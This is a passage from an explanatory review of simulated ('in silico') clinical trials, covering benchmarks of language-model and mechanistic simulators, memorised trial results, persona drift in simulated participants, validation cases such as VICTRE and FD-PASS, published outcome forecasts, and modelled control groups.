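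Some sellers acknowledge the limits of simulation. Nova's article states that "Simulated trials won't replace real ones." In *Synthetic Control Groups Don’t Work*, published by Unlearn.AI, the author admits once believing that AI might soon eliminate control groups and now calls the idea wrong, partly because modelled controls can bias a result. This position also favours Unlearn.AI's main product, which is used within randomised trials.

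### Training simulators on simulated evidence

Teslo argues that better models need better data from people, which only trials can provide. If simulations replaced many trials, trials would produce less of this data, and later simulators might be trained partly on the output of earlier ones.

Suppose a simulator overstates the effect of a type of blood pressure drug by 3 mmHg, and its results make up half the data used to train its successor. The successor would then overstate the effect by about 1.5 mmHg. If its builders tested the successor on new data with the same mixture of real and simulated results, they would find no average error, because the test data would overstate the effect by the same amount.

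This warning is about the future and mainly concerns data-driven models, although modellers could also calibrate a mechanistic model on simulated results. Supporters can reply that they want to replace only some trials, and that developers can label simulated records and leave them out when building new models. Labels would stop the error from spreading if every database kept them, but they would not make up for the missing human data, which would be scarcest for the types of product that companies no longer tested in people.

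## Whether simulators predict treatment effects

Sceptics argue about what a simulation can do in principle. Researchers have also begun to measure how well simulators predict the effects of real treatments. This is hard to measure because a model can predict trial results well without any information about the treatment.

Suppose 10% of patients in trials for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, go into remission on a placebo and 25% on a typical new drug. A model that predicts those two figures for every colitis trial will often be close, but it will also predict a benefit of 15 percentage points for a drug that has no effect.

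Scoring the model on the difference between the groups does not expose the problem. Suppose four new colitis drugs raise the remission rate by 25, 20, 15 and 0 percentage points. If the colitis model predicts 15 for every drug, its mean squared error (MSE) is 87.5. A cruder forecast that predicts 5 for every drug, the average effect across all diseases, has an MSE of 187.5. The colitis model's error is 53% lower, but it would be the same if the four drugs had swapped results.

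### Koyun's benchmark

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measures how much of a simulator's accuracy comes from information about the treatment. Koyun started with 30,119 completed phase 2 and phase 3 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and extracted 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 of them. A contrast is the main outcome in a treated group minus the same outcome in a comparison group from the same trial. In an audit of the first version, only 76 of 100 sampled pairs of groups were valid, partly because some pairs compared two doses of the same drug. After Koyun changed the pairing rules, 96 of 100 were valid.

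Each simulator makes two sets of predictions. The full version receives the whole description of the trial. The blind version receives the same description without the names and details of the treatments. It still gets the disease, the outcome, the entry criteria, the design, and whether the control was a placebo or another active treatment. Interventional skill is the share of the blind version's error that the full version removes:

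$$\text{interventional skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{full}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{blind}}}.$$

In the colitis example, the blind version predicts 15 every time. If the full version predicts 22, 18, 14 and 8, its MSE is 19.5 and its interventional skill is 1 − 19.5/87.5 = 0.78. A full version that also predicted 15 every time would score 0. If the treatment information made the predictions worse, the score would be negative.

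The main test used yes-or-no outcomes, such as remission, in 878 contrasts from 655 trials that posted their results in 2023 or later. One simulator was a conventional machine-learning model that Koyun trained on 3,136 earlier contrasts from the registry. The other three were language models, which predicted the difference from each trial's registered protocol without further training. The middle columns show how much each simulator reduced error compared with predicting the same average effect for every trial.

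| Simulator | Error removed, blind | Error removed, full | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained model | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The registry-trained model did better without the treatment information, although the "full" column alone suggests that all four simulators predict treatment effects. Koyun attributes this mostly to the way the model compresses text, in which details of the drug leave less space for details of the outcome. Other ways of encoding the text gave scores between −0.05 and 0, which suggests that the model had no detectable interventional skill.

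Koyun corrected the blind predictions for 246 contrasts using results from earlier trials of the same drug, but this did not help either: the skill was −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.05). This counts against the idea that a simulator can learn drug effects from a trial registry alone. A registry lists which drugs companies tested and what happened, but contains little information about how the drugs work.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only simulator with a clearly positive score, but it removed 46% of the error without treatment information and only 11 percentage points more with it. A perfect simulator could have reached an interventional skill of about 0.82 rather than 1, because real trial results vary partly by chance. Sonnet was also overconfident. Its 90% ranges contained the real result only 70% of the time.

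### Swapping the arms and substituting the drug

Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups to check whether Sonnet's predictions depend on which group gets which treatment. The predicted difference changed sign in 86% of the 742 contrasts where it had not been close to zero. The registry-trained model's prediction changed sign in only 7%, because its predictions depend little on word order. The swap shows that Sonnet distinguishes the treated group from the control group, but a model that always predicted that the drug would beat placebo would also pass this test.

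Koyun's other check, which is harder to pass, replaced the real treatment with an unrelated drug. Heart and metabolic trials got the hay fever medicine loratadine, and all others got the cholesterol drug ezetimibe. Sonnet's squared error rose to 87% above that of its blind version, so the drug's identity clearly affects its predictions. But in trials with a placebo or untreated control group, the average size of the predicted difference fell only from 18.6 points to 11.3, about 60% of the original, even though the substitute drugs should have done almost nothing. Perhaps Sonnet was predicting what trials of that kind usually find.

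The prompts in both checks included the group labels posted with each trial's results. These labels sometimes hint at the outcome. Sonnet's interventional skill was 0.27 with them and 0.20 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the score is a lower bound

Koyun calls interventional skill a lower bound on what treatment information contributes, because the blind version still contains clues to the treatment and the score measures only what the drug's identity adds to them. A colitis trial that admits only patients who have never taken a biologic drug, for example, is probably testing an advanced therapy. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the hidden drug's class from the blind descriptions in 45% of contrasts, against 2% by chance, and named the exact drug in 21%.

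A simulator may be less accurate for an untested drug than it was for old trials. A language model may score well on an old trial because its training data included the result, which would not help with a new drug.

### Memorised results

The cleanest way to rule out memory is to test a model on trials that finished after its training data end. Sonnet's data run to January 2026, and none of the 878 contrasts is recent enough. Koyun therefore used Llama 3.1 70B, whose data end in December 2023, and found 217 suitable contrasts from 152 trials.

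On these, Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12), compared with 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) on the rest. Memorisation would produce such a gap, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.24 to 0.06, so the gap may be due to chance. With the posted group labels added, the skill was 0.09 on both sets. Sonnet's skill of 0.20 could come from general pharmacology, remembered results or both, and Koyun makes no claim about which.

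*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows that language models recognise trials. Given the design details of 675 phase 3 cancer trials, four models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. The models' main task was to forecast whether a trial would be completed, not whether the drug works.

A model that recognised a trial did not always remember how it ended. Claude Opus 5.5 was better than GPT-5.5 at forecasting whether trials would be completed. Memorisation would have made its lead largest on trials that only Claude could have seen in training, but the lead was smallest on those trials and largest on trials too recent for either model to have seen.

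Memorised results could also be a problem in randomised trials that use a language model to make their estimates more precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that a model already exposed to the outcomes could bias the estimate, because its predictions would no longer rest only on pre-treatment information. This matters when researchers reanalyse old trials to show that a method works. In a new trial, the outcomes do not exist yet when the model makes its predictions.

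### Language models as trial participants

Researchers have also used language models to simulate participants, mostly in experiments on attitudes and behaviour. They typically give the model a person's age, sex, country and opinions, along with the message or offer that the treated group received, and ask how this person would respond.

Some of the results are encouraging. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) cites a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues that forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but were too large on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments. But the models also produced significant results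 for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, and in a drug trial, errors like that would make useless drugs look effective.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether realistic simulated answers come with accurate estimates of treatment effects. It used an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 interventions meant to change views about climate change. Three small language models simulated each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that paid for trees to be planted.

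The models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as those of two ordinary regressions. But their predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The predicted effects were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (rank correlation 0.10).

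Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose their prompts using only the control group, as a researcher would have to before a trial. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the real answers of six similar people. It increased the error in the estimated treatment effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error for tree planting rose from 8 points to 44.

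In the simulations, behaviour also correlated too strongly with belief. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. In one model's simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values to behaviour. A drug simulator would have a similar flaw if it made a blood marker correlate too strongly with survival.

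### Fine-tuning on a pilot of the same trial

A model might do better with data from the trial it simulates. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tried this with two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They fine-tuned four language models on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial and tested them on another three fifths. They also tested models without fine-tuning and models fine-tuned on other vaccination studies.

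Without pilot data, the predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the test sample. The four models fine-tuned on other studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Training on the pilot made the simulated people look much more like the real ones. More than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates were within the range that chance alone would produce. But in Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points in their predicted effects for the five treatments, while a forecast of no effect for any treatment had an error of 2.3. The pilot's own estimates were more accurate, with an error of 1.7.

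These differences are too small to rank the methods. Chance variation in the test sample could produce an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so even a perfect forecast might have looked no better. More tellingly, the Swedish models copied the pilot, including its errors, and showed a small effect of the payment because the pilot happened to show one. In Ghana, the models mostly learned which of the named pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was little use for other villages.

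Batistoni and colleagues also used the predictions to make the trial's estimates more precise. In Sweden, this improved precision by as much as adding up to 15% more participants would have. A simple regression on four questions about vaccines achieved the equivalent of 9% to 15% more. In Ghana, they could not distinguish any gain from zero, whereas spreading the same number of participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41% without a language model.

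### Matching averages

Developers often validate simulated participants by checking that their average answers fall within the human range. Nakajima points out that this check does little to test whether a simulation predicts a treatment effect. If the acceptable range for cooperation in a game is 36% to 63%, a simulation can pass under both conditions with an effect anywhere from −27 to +27 percentage points.

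Nakajima created 16 personas with GPT-4.1 and had them play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Average cooperation was within the human range in three of four conditions and just below it in the fourth. The treatment, raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, increased cooperation by about 8 points, but the interval ran from about −17 to +33.

The wording of the instructions could matter far more. In a version without personas, rewording and moving one sentence raised the number of cooperative first moves from 0 to 37 out of 40. The study had no matching human experiment and used only one main model, so it shows a weakness in a common check but does not measure how often simulations fail.

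### When the treatment changes the simulated person

One reason simulators can get treatment effects wrong is that the simulated people may differ between the two groups. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test of two AI health coaches. The researcher tells a language model to play a 30-year-old man and has him talk to each coach. One coach uses technical language about training, so the model may start to play a serious athlete with that coach and someone who rarely exercises with the other.

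Suppose athletes rate any coach 8 out of 10 and other men rate any coach 6. If the model plays an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 30% of those with the other coach, the average ratings will be 7.6 and 6.6. The technical coach appears one point better, although the two are equally good.

In symbols, let $L$ be the traits in the prompt, $x$ the traits left out of it, and $a$ the treatment. A randomised trial estimates

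$$E[Y(a) \mid L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x, L]\;P(x \mid L),$$

where the mix of people, $P(x \mid L)$, is the same for both treatments. The language model instead produces

$$E[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x, L]\;P(x \mid a, L),$$

where the mix depends on the treatment. Using the same prompt for both groups therefore does not do the work of random assignment, and the result resembles an observational study. The Tokyo hospital simulator could go wrong in the same way when a user adds a blood transfusion to a record.

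Lin and colleagues look for this drift by asking the simulated person about things the treatment cannot change, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the groups, the simulated people differ too. Tests with several models on opinion surveys and on conversations about books and films found such differences, though their size varied widely.

The drift often shrank when the researchers added more details to the description and kept them the same in both groups. General facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while answers to questions closely related to the experiment usually reduced it. The estimated effects also changed at first and then settled, but the study did not compare them with human results, so it cannot show whether they settled on the right value. A later study, *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), adds that drift can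 make an effect depend on incidental details of presentation even when the simulated person still reports the intended traits.

### What validation would need

Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones. The model's training data must not include the experiments used to test it, or experiments like those it will be used for. Its errors must also not distort the researchers' estimates.

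Few studies come close to meeting the first condition. In a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people, only one tested the models on new scenarios. The second condition is harder to meet, because high accuracy is not enough. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the model's errors differ between the groups that researchers are comparing, so the errors do not cancel out. Researchers can rule this out only with the human data that the simulation was meant to replace.

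They recommend calibrating on a human sample instead. Suppose a model predicts that 62% of 1,000 simulated patients will recover on a new drug. The model also predicted that 60% of 100 real patients who took the drug would recover, but only 52% did. Subtracting the 8-point error from 62% gives an estimate of 54%. If the real patients are a random sample of the same population, this correction removes the model's average error, however large it is.

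The correction requires real patients who have taken the drug, so it can make a trial smaller but cannot replace it. The gains so far are also modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, or about 13% more. A prognostic score achieved a similar gain in the AWARE trial.

### From behaviour to drugs

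None of these studies tests whether the findings on behaviour carry over to drugs, and there are reasons to expect some differences. A drug's effect depends mainly on biology, and language models learn from papers and textbooks that describe much of it. Drug effects also vary more. In Koyun's test set, the standard deviation of the differences between groups was about 22 points, while the five Swedish treatments had effects between −2 and 5. Large differences between treatments make a good model's skill easier to detect. Li and Ji also used small, older models, and warn that their results may not hold for larger ones or for other subjects.

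The general warning does apply to medical treatments, because Koyun found the same gap in trials of them, with most of the accuracy coming from information other than the treatment. The findings on drift matter for any simulator that learns from text or records in which sicker people receive different treatments. The behavioural results apply most directly to participants' behaviour in a drug trial, such as skipping doses or dropping out.

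These studies are much weaker evidence about mechanistic models, which none of them tested. In a mechanistic model, the treatment does not change which patient is simulated, because the modeller fixes the patient's parameters before adding the drug. However, the equation for the drug can still be wrong. Koyun's approach could help detect this error if researchers compared the model's predictions with a blind forecast, such as the average effect of earlier drugs for the same disease. But a mechanistic model usually covers one disease or one type of drug, so there may be only a handful of trials to test it on, compared with Koyun's 655.

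## Whether simulated trials match real ones

Researchers who model a single device or disease in detail usually test their simulator by checking whether its results agree with those of one completed trial.

Agreement between a simulated trial and a human one is weaker evidence for the simulator if the modellers already knew the human result. A simulated trial involves dozens of choices, such as the size of the tumours or the definition of success, and modellers may, without meaning to cheat, revise these until the results look right. If each version of a poor simulator has a 20% chance of coming close to the human result by luck, and the modellers try ten independent versions, the chance that at least one comes close is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A forecast made before anyone knows the human result avoids this problem.

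### Mammograms of 2,986 virtual women

The FDA's simulated VICTRE trial compared standard mammograms, which are flat X-ray images, with tomosynthesis (3D mammography), which combines X-rays from many angles into a stack of thin slices. A human trial had already compared the two on the same Siemens machine to support an application for approval. Its analysis covered 326 women, 104 of them with cancer, and 31 radiologists read the images.

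VICTRE's software inserted lesions into 1,944 of the 2,986 virtual women, according to *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. Each lesion was either a 5 mm mass with spiky edges or a cluster of five microcalcifications, specks of calcium each less than 0.2 mm wide.

Thirty computer readers then examined small patches of the images and gave each patch a score. These readers are short formulas, much simpler than the neural networks in today's medical AI tools. A reader reduces each patch to five numbers, $v$, which measure how strongly the patch resembles five patterns of concentric rings. From 100 pairs of training patches, it learns the average of these numbers with a lesion, $\bar v_1$, and without one, $\bar v_0$, and how the numbers vary together, $K$. The score is

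$$t = (\bar v_1 - \bar v_0)^{\top} K^{-1} v,$$

which gives the most weight to the patterns that best separate the two kinds of patch. For tomosynthesis, the reader applies the patterns to every slice.

The trial's main outcome was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a lesion than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The table shows the AUC for each method and the gain from tomosynthesis, with standard errors in brackets.

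| Lesions | Virtual: standard → 3D | Virtual gain | Human: standard → 3D | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.901 → 0.960 | 0.059 (0.006) | 0.818 → 0.861 | 0.043 (0.017) |
| Masses | 0.830 → 0.921 | 0.090 (0.008) | 0.858 → 0.923 | 0.065 (0.017) |
| Microcalcifications | 0.971 → 0.998 | 0.027 (0.004) | 0.796 → 0.749 | −0.047 (0.032) |

The overall gains in the simulated and human trials differ by 0.016, which chance could easily explain. However, the human trial was too small to test the simulation strictly, since any simulated gain between about 0.01 and 0.08 would have agreed with it.

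The simulated and human trials' results for microcalcifications point in opposite directions, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The VICTRE paper still calls the two trials consistent, because in both of them tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with microcalcifications. It suggests several reasons for the gap, including that the simulated patients did not move and that the human trial defined calcified lesions more broadly. It also concludes that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly outperforms" standard mammography for microcalcifications. The radiologists' results do not support that confidence, which comes from reading thousands of simulated clusters, all copies of one design.

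The overall agreement also depends on the mix of lesions. VICTRE used equal numbers of masses and microcalcifications, whereas the human trial had about three times as many masses as microcalcifications. With the human trial's mix, VICTRE's gain would have been about 0.074, further from the radiologists' 0.043, though chance could still explain the difference.

The computer readers had an easier task than the radiologists. As Badano explains, they knew the lesion's shape and location in advance and only had to decide whether it was there. Not having to search may favour tomosynthesis, where a radiologist has to look through dozens of slices instead of one flat image. The 30 computer readers also differed only in their training images, so they probably varied much less than the 31 radiologists, who had different skills and experience.

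The VICTRE team took precautions against tuning the simulation to produce the expected result. They adjusted the lesions until performance on standard mammograms was close to published values, but they did not analyse performance on tomosynthesis while developing the models, and they fixed all the models before the pilot study. The size of the gain from tomosynthesis is therefore a real result of the simulation, though the direction of the gain was a weaker test because the FDA had first approved tomosynthesis in 2011.

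### What later screening trials found

About a third of the women in the human trial had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in routine screening. Several large randomised trials have since compared tomosynthesis with standard mammography in routine screening. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) reports on one of them, TOSYMA, which enrolled nearly 100,000 women in Germany. Tomosynthesis found 7.1 invasive cancers per 1,000 women, and standard mammography found 4.8. Doctors called back similar shares of women for further tests, 4.9% after tomosynthesis and 5.1% after standard mammography, according to The ASCO Post's *breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis plus synthesized mammography*.

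A higher AUC means that readers can find more cancers without raising more false alarms, as happened in TOSYMA. Those detection rates were published in 2022, four years after VICTRE, so the simulation correctly predicted a result its builders could not have known. It may also have been right about microcalcifications. *Radiological Tumor Signs of Breast Cancer in UICC Stage I* (Weigel, Hense and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the signs that account for TOSYMA's extra early cancers, though most of the increase came from combinations of signs or from other signs.

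AuntMinnieEurope's *DBT alone is safe for population-based screening* reports that a Norwegian trial of nearly 29,000 women found no significant difference in the share of women with a cancer detected at screening. Human trials of the same question can evidently disagree, perhaps because the machines, readers or women differ. No simulation could have matched both trials, and it seems unfair to demand that a simulated trial agree with human trials more closely than they agree with each other.

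Finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, because some of them would never have become dangerous. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a normal result. In TOSYMA there were 14.2 invasive interval cancers per 10,000 women with tomosynthesis and 18.6 with standard mammography, a difference that could be due to chance. Tomosynthesis found 23 more cancers per 10,000 women at screening but prevented few interval cancers, if any. *Histological subtype and receptor characteristics of cancers detected or missed*, which analyses two other trials with 82,938 women, also describes any effect on interval cancers as small.

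The largest trial, TMIST, has not reported yet. It randomly assigned 108,508 women to one method or the other and will compare how many in each group develop advanced breast cancer. Follow-up runs through 2027, and the main results may appear in 2028 at the earliest, according to ECOG-ACRIN's *More than 108,000 women across the world joined the TMIST*.

### Flow diverters for brain aneurysms

Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues tested the Pipeline, a flow-slowing mesh tube, in an aneurysm simulation called FD-PASS. The predicted success rate was 83% at normal blood pressure and 67% at high blood pressure, or 75% overall. The researchers compared this with three human studies and concluded that the simulation had replicated them.

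| | FD-PASS | PUFS | ASPIRe | PREMIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms | 82, each simulated twice | 109 | 207 | 141 |
| Average size | 9.1 mm | 18.2 mm | 14.5 mm | 5.0 mm |
| More than one device | 0% | 98% | 19% | 6% |
| Aneurysm closed | 83% or 67% | 74% at 6 months, 87% at 1 year, 95% at 5 years | 75% at about 8 months | 77% at 1 year |

The simulation's overall figure of 75% is very close to the results of ASPIRe and PREMIER, but the patients differed. Aneurysms were on average twice as large in PUFS as in the simulation, and about half as large in PREMIER. Nearly all the PUFS patients also received more than one device.

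The agreement is worse when the comparison is limited to aneurysms of similar size. For those larger than 10 mm, the type treated in PUFS, the simulated success rate was 62% across both blood pressures. In PUFS, 74% had closed after six months and 87% after a year. For smaller aneurysms, the simulated rate was 81%, compared with 77% in PREMIER. Large aneurysms thus did much worse than small ones in the simulation, but better after a year in the human studies. The extra devices used in PUFS may explain this, and the simulation's 26 large aneurysms are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, the overall rates seem to match partly by luck.

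The simulation also does not predict when an aneurysm will close. It computes blood flow over three heartbeats and counts a fall of more than 35% in average speed as success. In PUFS, the share of closed aneurysms rose by 21 percentage points between six months and five years, so the simulation's apparent accuracy depends on which follow-up result it is compared with.

The 35% threshold came from a study of only 12 patients. Even if it classified all 12 correctly, its true accuracy could be as low as 74%. Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues tried two other criteria, which gave success rates of 78% and 83%, and concluded that the choice of criterion made little difference.

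Neither FD-PASS nor the three human studies had a control group, so their agreement doesn't directly test whether the simulation can predict a treatment effect. It is some evidence that the simulation can predict how often aneurysms close after treatment.

At normal blood pressure, the simulated device succeeded in 92% of aneurysms without a side branch and 71% of those with one. Other clinical studies had already linked side branches to failure, and the 35% threshold was not chosen to reproduce that link.

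The prediction about high blood pressure is riskier, because none of the three human studies had reported such an effect. It is also easy to test. The studies recorded whether each of their 440 patients had hypertension, and about half did. If the true success rates were 83% and 67%, the combined data would show a significant difference about 97% of the time. (The difference might be smaller in practice, because many people with hypertension take drugs that lower their blood pressure.)

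### Removing clots after a stroke

The European project INSIST built a simulator for strokes in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. *In silico trials for treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Miller, Padmos and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. A statistical model fitted to 3,180 patients in a Dutch registry generates the virtual patients. Physical models compute the blood flow and how much brain tissue dies, and another statistical model turns the damage into a disability score.

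As a demonstration, the researchers simulated the same patients twice, once with the blocked artery reopened in everyone and once with it reopened in no one. This shows the best and worst possible results of treatment, but it does not test a treatment, because the researchers decided in advance whether it would work.

A later version also simulated thrombectomy, in which a doctor pulls the clot out with a mesh device. A full physical simulation of one procedure took 19 to 50 hours on 28 processors, far too long for a large trial. Miller, Konduri and colleagues (*In silico thrombectomy trials for acute ischemic stroke*, 2023) therefore trained a fast statistical model on 184 successful simulations in arteries copied from 100 patients. The model uses eight measurements, including clot length and artery width, to predict whether the procedure will work.

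The researchers compared the simulated trial with MR CLEAN, the 2015 trial that showed the benefit of adding thrombectomy to clot-dissolving drugs. A similar share of arteries reopened in both (p = 0.6). A high p-value means only that the comparison detected no difference. For example, with 200 real and 200 virtual patients and success rates around 60%, a p-value of 0.6 would correspond to an observed gap of about 2.5 percentage points, but the simulator's true error could be as large as 12 points.

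Patients and doctors want to know whether thrombectomy reduces disability, not just whether it reopens the artery, and the simulation did not pass the test on disability. The project's final report, CORDIS's *IN-Silico trials for treatment of acute Ischemic STroke*, states that when compared with MR CLEAN, the simulated trial was credible only for the result of the procedure itself, and only for clots in one segment of one artery. This is disappointing, especially as the 2021 version had used MR CLEAN data to fit its formula for disability, but it is unusually useful to other researchers because it shows where the simulator stops being reliable.

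Given this result, INSIST limited its two exploratory trials to the outcome of the procedure. In one, clots with more blood cells were easier to remove, which fits observations in patients. In the other, a newer device did better than an older one, but nobody had yet validated the model of the newer device.

A simulation can also appear more conclusive than the human data behind it. *Treatment Efficacy Analysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke Patients Using In Silico Modeling* describes a machine-learning model that predicted the area of brain damage in each patient under three treatment outcomes. The predictions differed significantly between outcomes, while the real damage showed the same trend without reaching statistical significance. The paper cites this as a sign that simulation could make trials smaller. But the extra precision comes from simulating all three outcomes for every patient, which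 does not correct errors in the model's treatment effects.

### Forecasts from BioinvestGPT

BioinvestGPT says it uses DNA sequencing data to simulate people who meet a trial's entry criteria, then applies a model of the drug. The company gave Reuters its forecasts in advance, and the first six are listed in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success* (Beasley, 2026).

| Product | Forecast | Correct |
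|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | No meaningful benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure in its first trial | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | No |

The most impressive forecast is probably the one for del-desiran. Novartis expected the drug's annual sales to peak at $5 billion, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed, so investors had expected a better result.

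Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, but in the trial it did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. The simulator was wrong about a drug that acts on a surrogate, as doctors had been about the drugs in CAST. Bragi Lovetrue, a co-founder of BioinvestGPT, told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong" by ignoring inherited differences in the size of the particle. That may be true, but it is easy to find an explanation once the result is known, so the corrected model would still have to predict the result of the next such trial.

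Someone tossing a coin can get six forecasts right or wrong in $2^6 = 64$ equally likely ways. In one of these all six are right, and in six of them exactly five are right, so the chance of doing at least as well as BioinvestGPT is

$$\frac{6+1}{64} \approx 11\%.$$

With only six results, the company's true accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. A coin toss is also a weak baseline, because predicting failure or a weak benefit for every product would have been right for four of the six.

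In October, BioinvestGPT also predicted that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in two phase 3 trials in lupus, and that Takeda's zasocitinib would fail in phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The four trials test only two drugs. If litifilimab doesn't work in lupus, both lupus trials will probably fail, so predicting both correctly would be only slightly stronger evidence of BioinvestGPT's accuracy than predicting one.

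Takeda and Biogen were both sceptical. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, said that AI is not close to making definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen said that only two biologic drugs have won approval for lupus, so an algorithm that relies on past trials may tend to predict failure. Her objection applies to any forecaster that uses a disease's trial history. A correct prediction of failure in lupus would be weak evidence that the simulator models litifilimab accurately, because it would be much less surprising than a correct prediction of success.

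According to Beasley, QuantHealth has published simulations of colitis and cholesterol drug trials. Outsiders can examine the published work, but a simulation is a forecast only if it appeared before the trial's results.

### What a convincing record would need

A developer should register each forecast publicly before the results are known, with a clear rule for deciding whether it was right. Without such a rule, a forecast of "weak benefit" could be counted as right whether the trial narrowly succeeded or narrowly failed. The developer should also freeze the simulator and state which data were used to develop it, so that readers do not credit a later version with an earlier one's forecasts.

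Any assessment of how accurately simulations predict trial results has to count all the forecasts, including those of companies that nobody writes about. If ten companies each guessed the results of six trials, with a 50% chance of being right each time, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them got five or more right. That company would have the best record to show investors and journalists.

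A simulator's record of forecasts also has to be long enough. About 55% of drugs pass phase 3, so a forecaster who always predicts success will be right about 55% of the time. It would take about 40 forecasts to show reliably that a simulator with a true accuracy of 75% does better, and more if many of them concerned the same drugs.

Probabilities are more informative than a plain yes or no. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave, $p_i$, and the outcome, $o_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

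$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who always gives a 55% chance of success will score about 0.25. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time and claims to be 75% sure will score 0.19. If the same forecaster claims to be 95% sure, the score rises to 0.23, and most of the advantage over the constant 55% forecast disappears.

To replace a trial, a simulator would also have to predict the size of the effect. Investors may only need to know whether a trial will succeed, but doctors and regulators need to know how large the benefit is so they can weigh it against the side effects. The developer should publish an expected effect with a range, and over many trials a 90% range should contain the real result about 90% of the time.

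The last requirement is a fair comparison with other forecasts. A panel of specialists could forecast the same trials on the same day from the drug's earlier results, and a simple statistical model could forecast them from past success rates for each disease and phase. If the simulator did no better than these, companies could get equally good forecasts for less money. Running the simulator without the drug's identity, as in Koyun's benchmark, would show how much the model of the drug contributes.

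Developers of imaging simulations could use TMIST to build such a record. Its main results are at least a year away, so a team could publish now how many advanced cancers it expects in each group. VICTRE could not make this forecast, because its tumours do not grow. A simulator would need a model of how breast cancers develop between screenings, which could be calibrated with the interval cancers in TOSYMA.

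## Whether a modelled control group can replace a real one

A company that wants to enrol fewer control patients in its trial can use data from past patients who did not receive the new drug. External controls are real patients from earlier trials, disease registries or hospital records, whose outcomes the company compares with those of its own treated patients. A virtual control is a model's prediction of how one treated patient would have fared without the drug. Because the model is trained on the same kinds of records, virtual controls share many of the weaknesses of external controls.

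A company can use either kind of control alongside a smaller concurrent group, which Yang calls augmentation, or without a concurrent group, which Yang calls replacement.

### Eight points of benefit from a useless drug

Suppose all $n$ patients in a trial get the drug. The usual estimate of its effect is the average outcome the investigators observed minus the average outcome the model $\hat f$ predicted without the drug:

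$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - \hat f(X_i)\right].$$

Each observed $Y_i$ is the outcome with treatment, $Y_i(1)$. Adding and subtracting the unseen outcome without treatment, $Y_i(0)$, splits the expected result in two:

$$E[Y(1)-\hat f(X)] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)]}_{\text{treatment effect}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)-\hat f(X)]}_{\text{model's average error}}.$$

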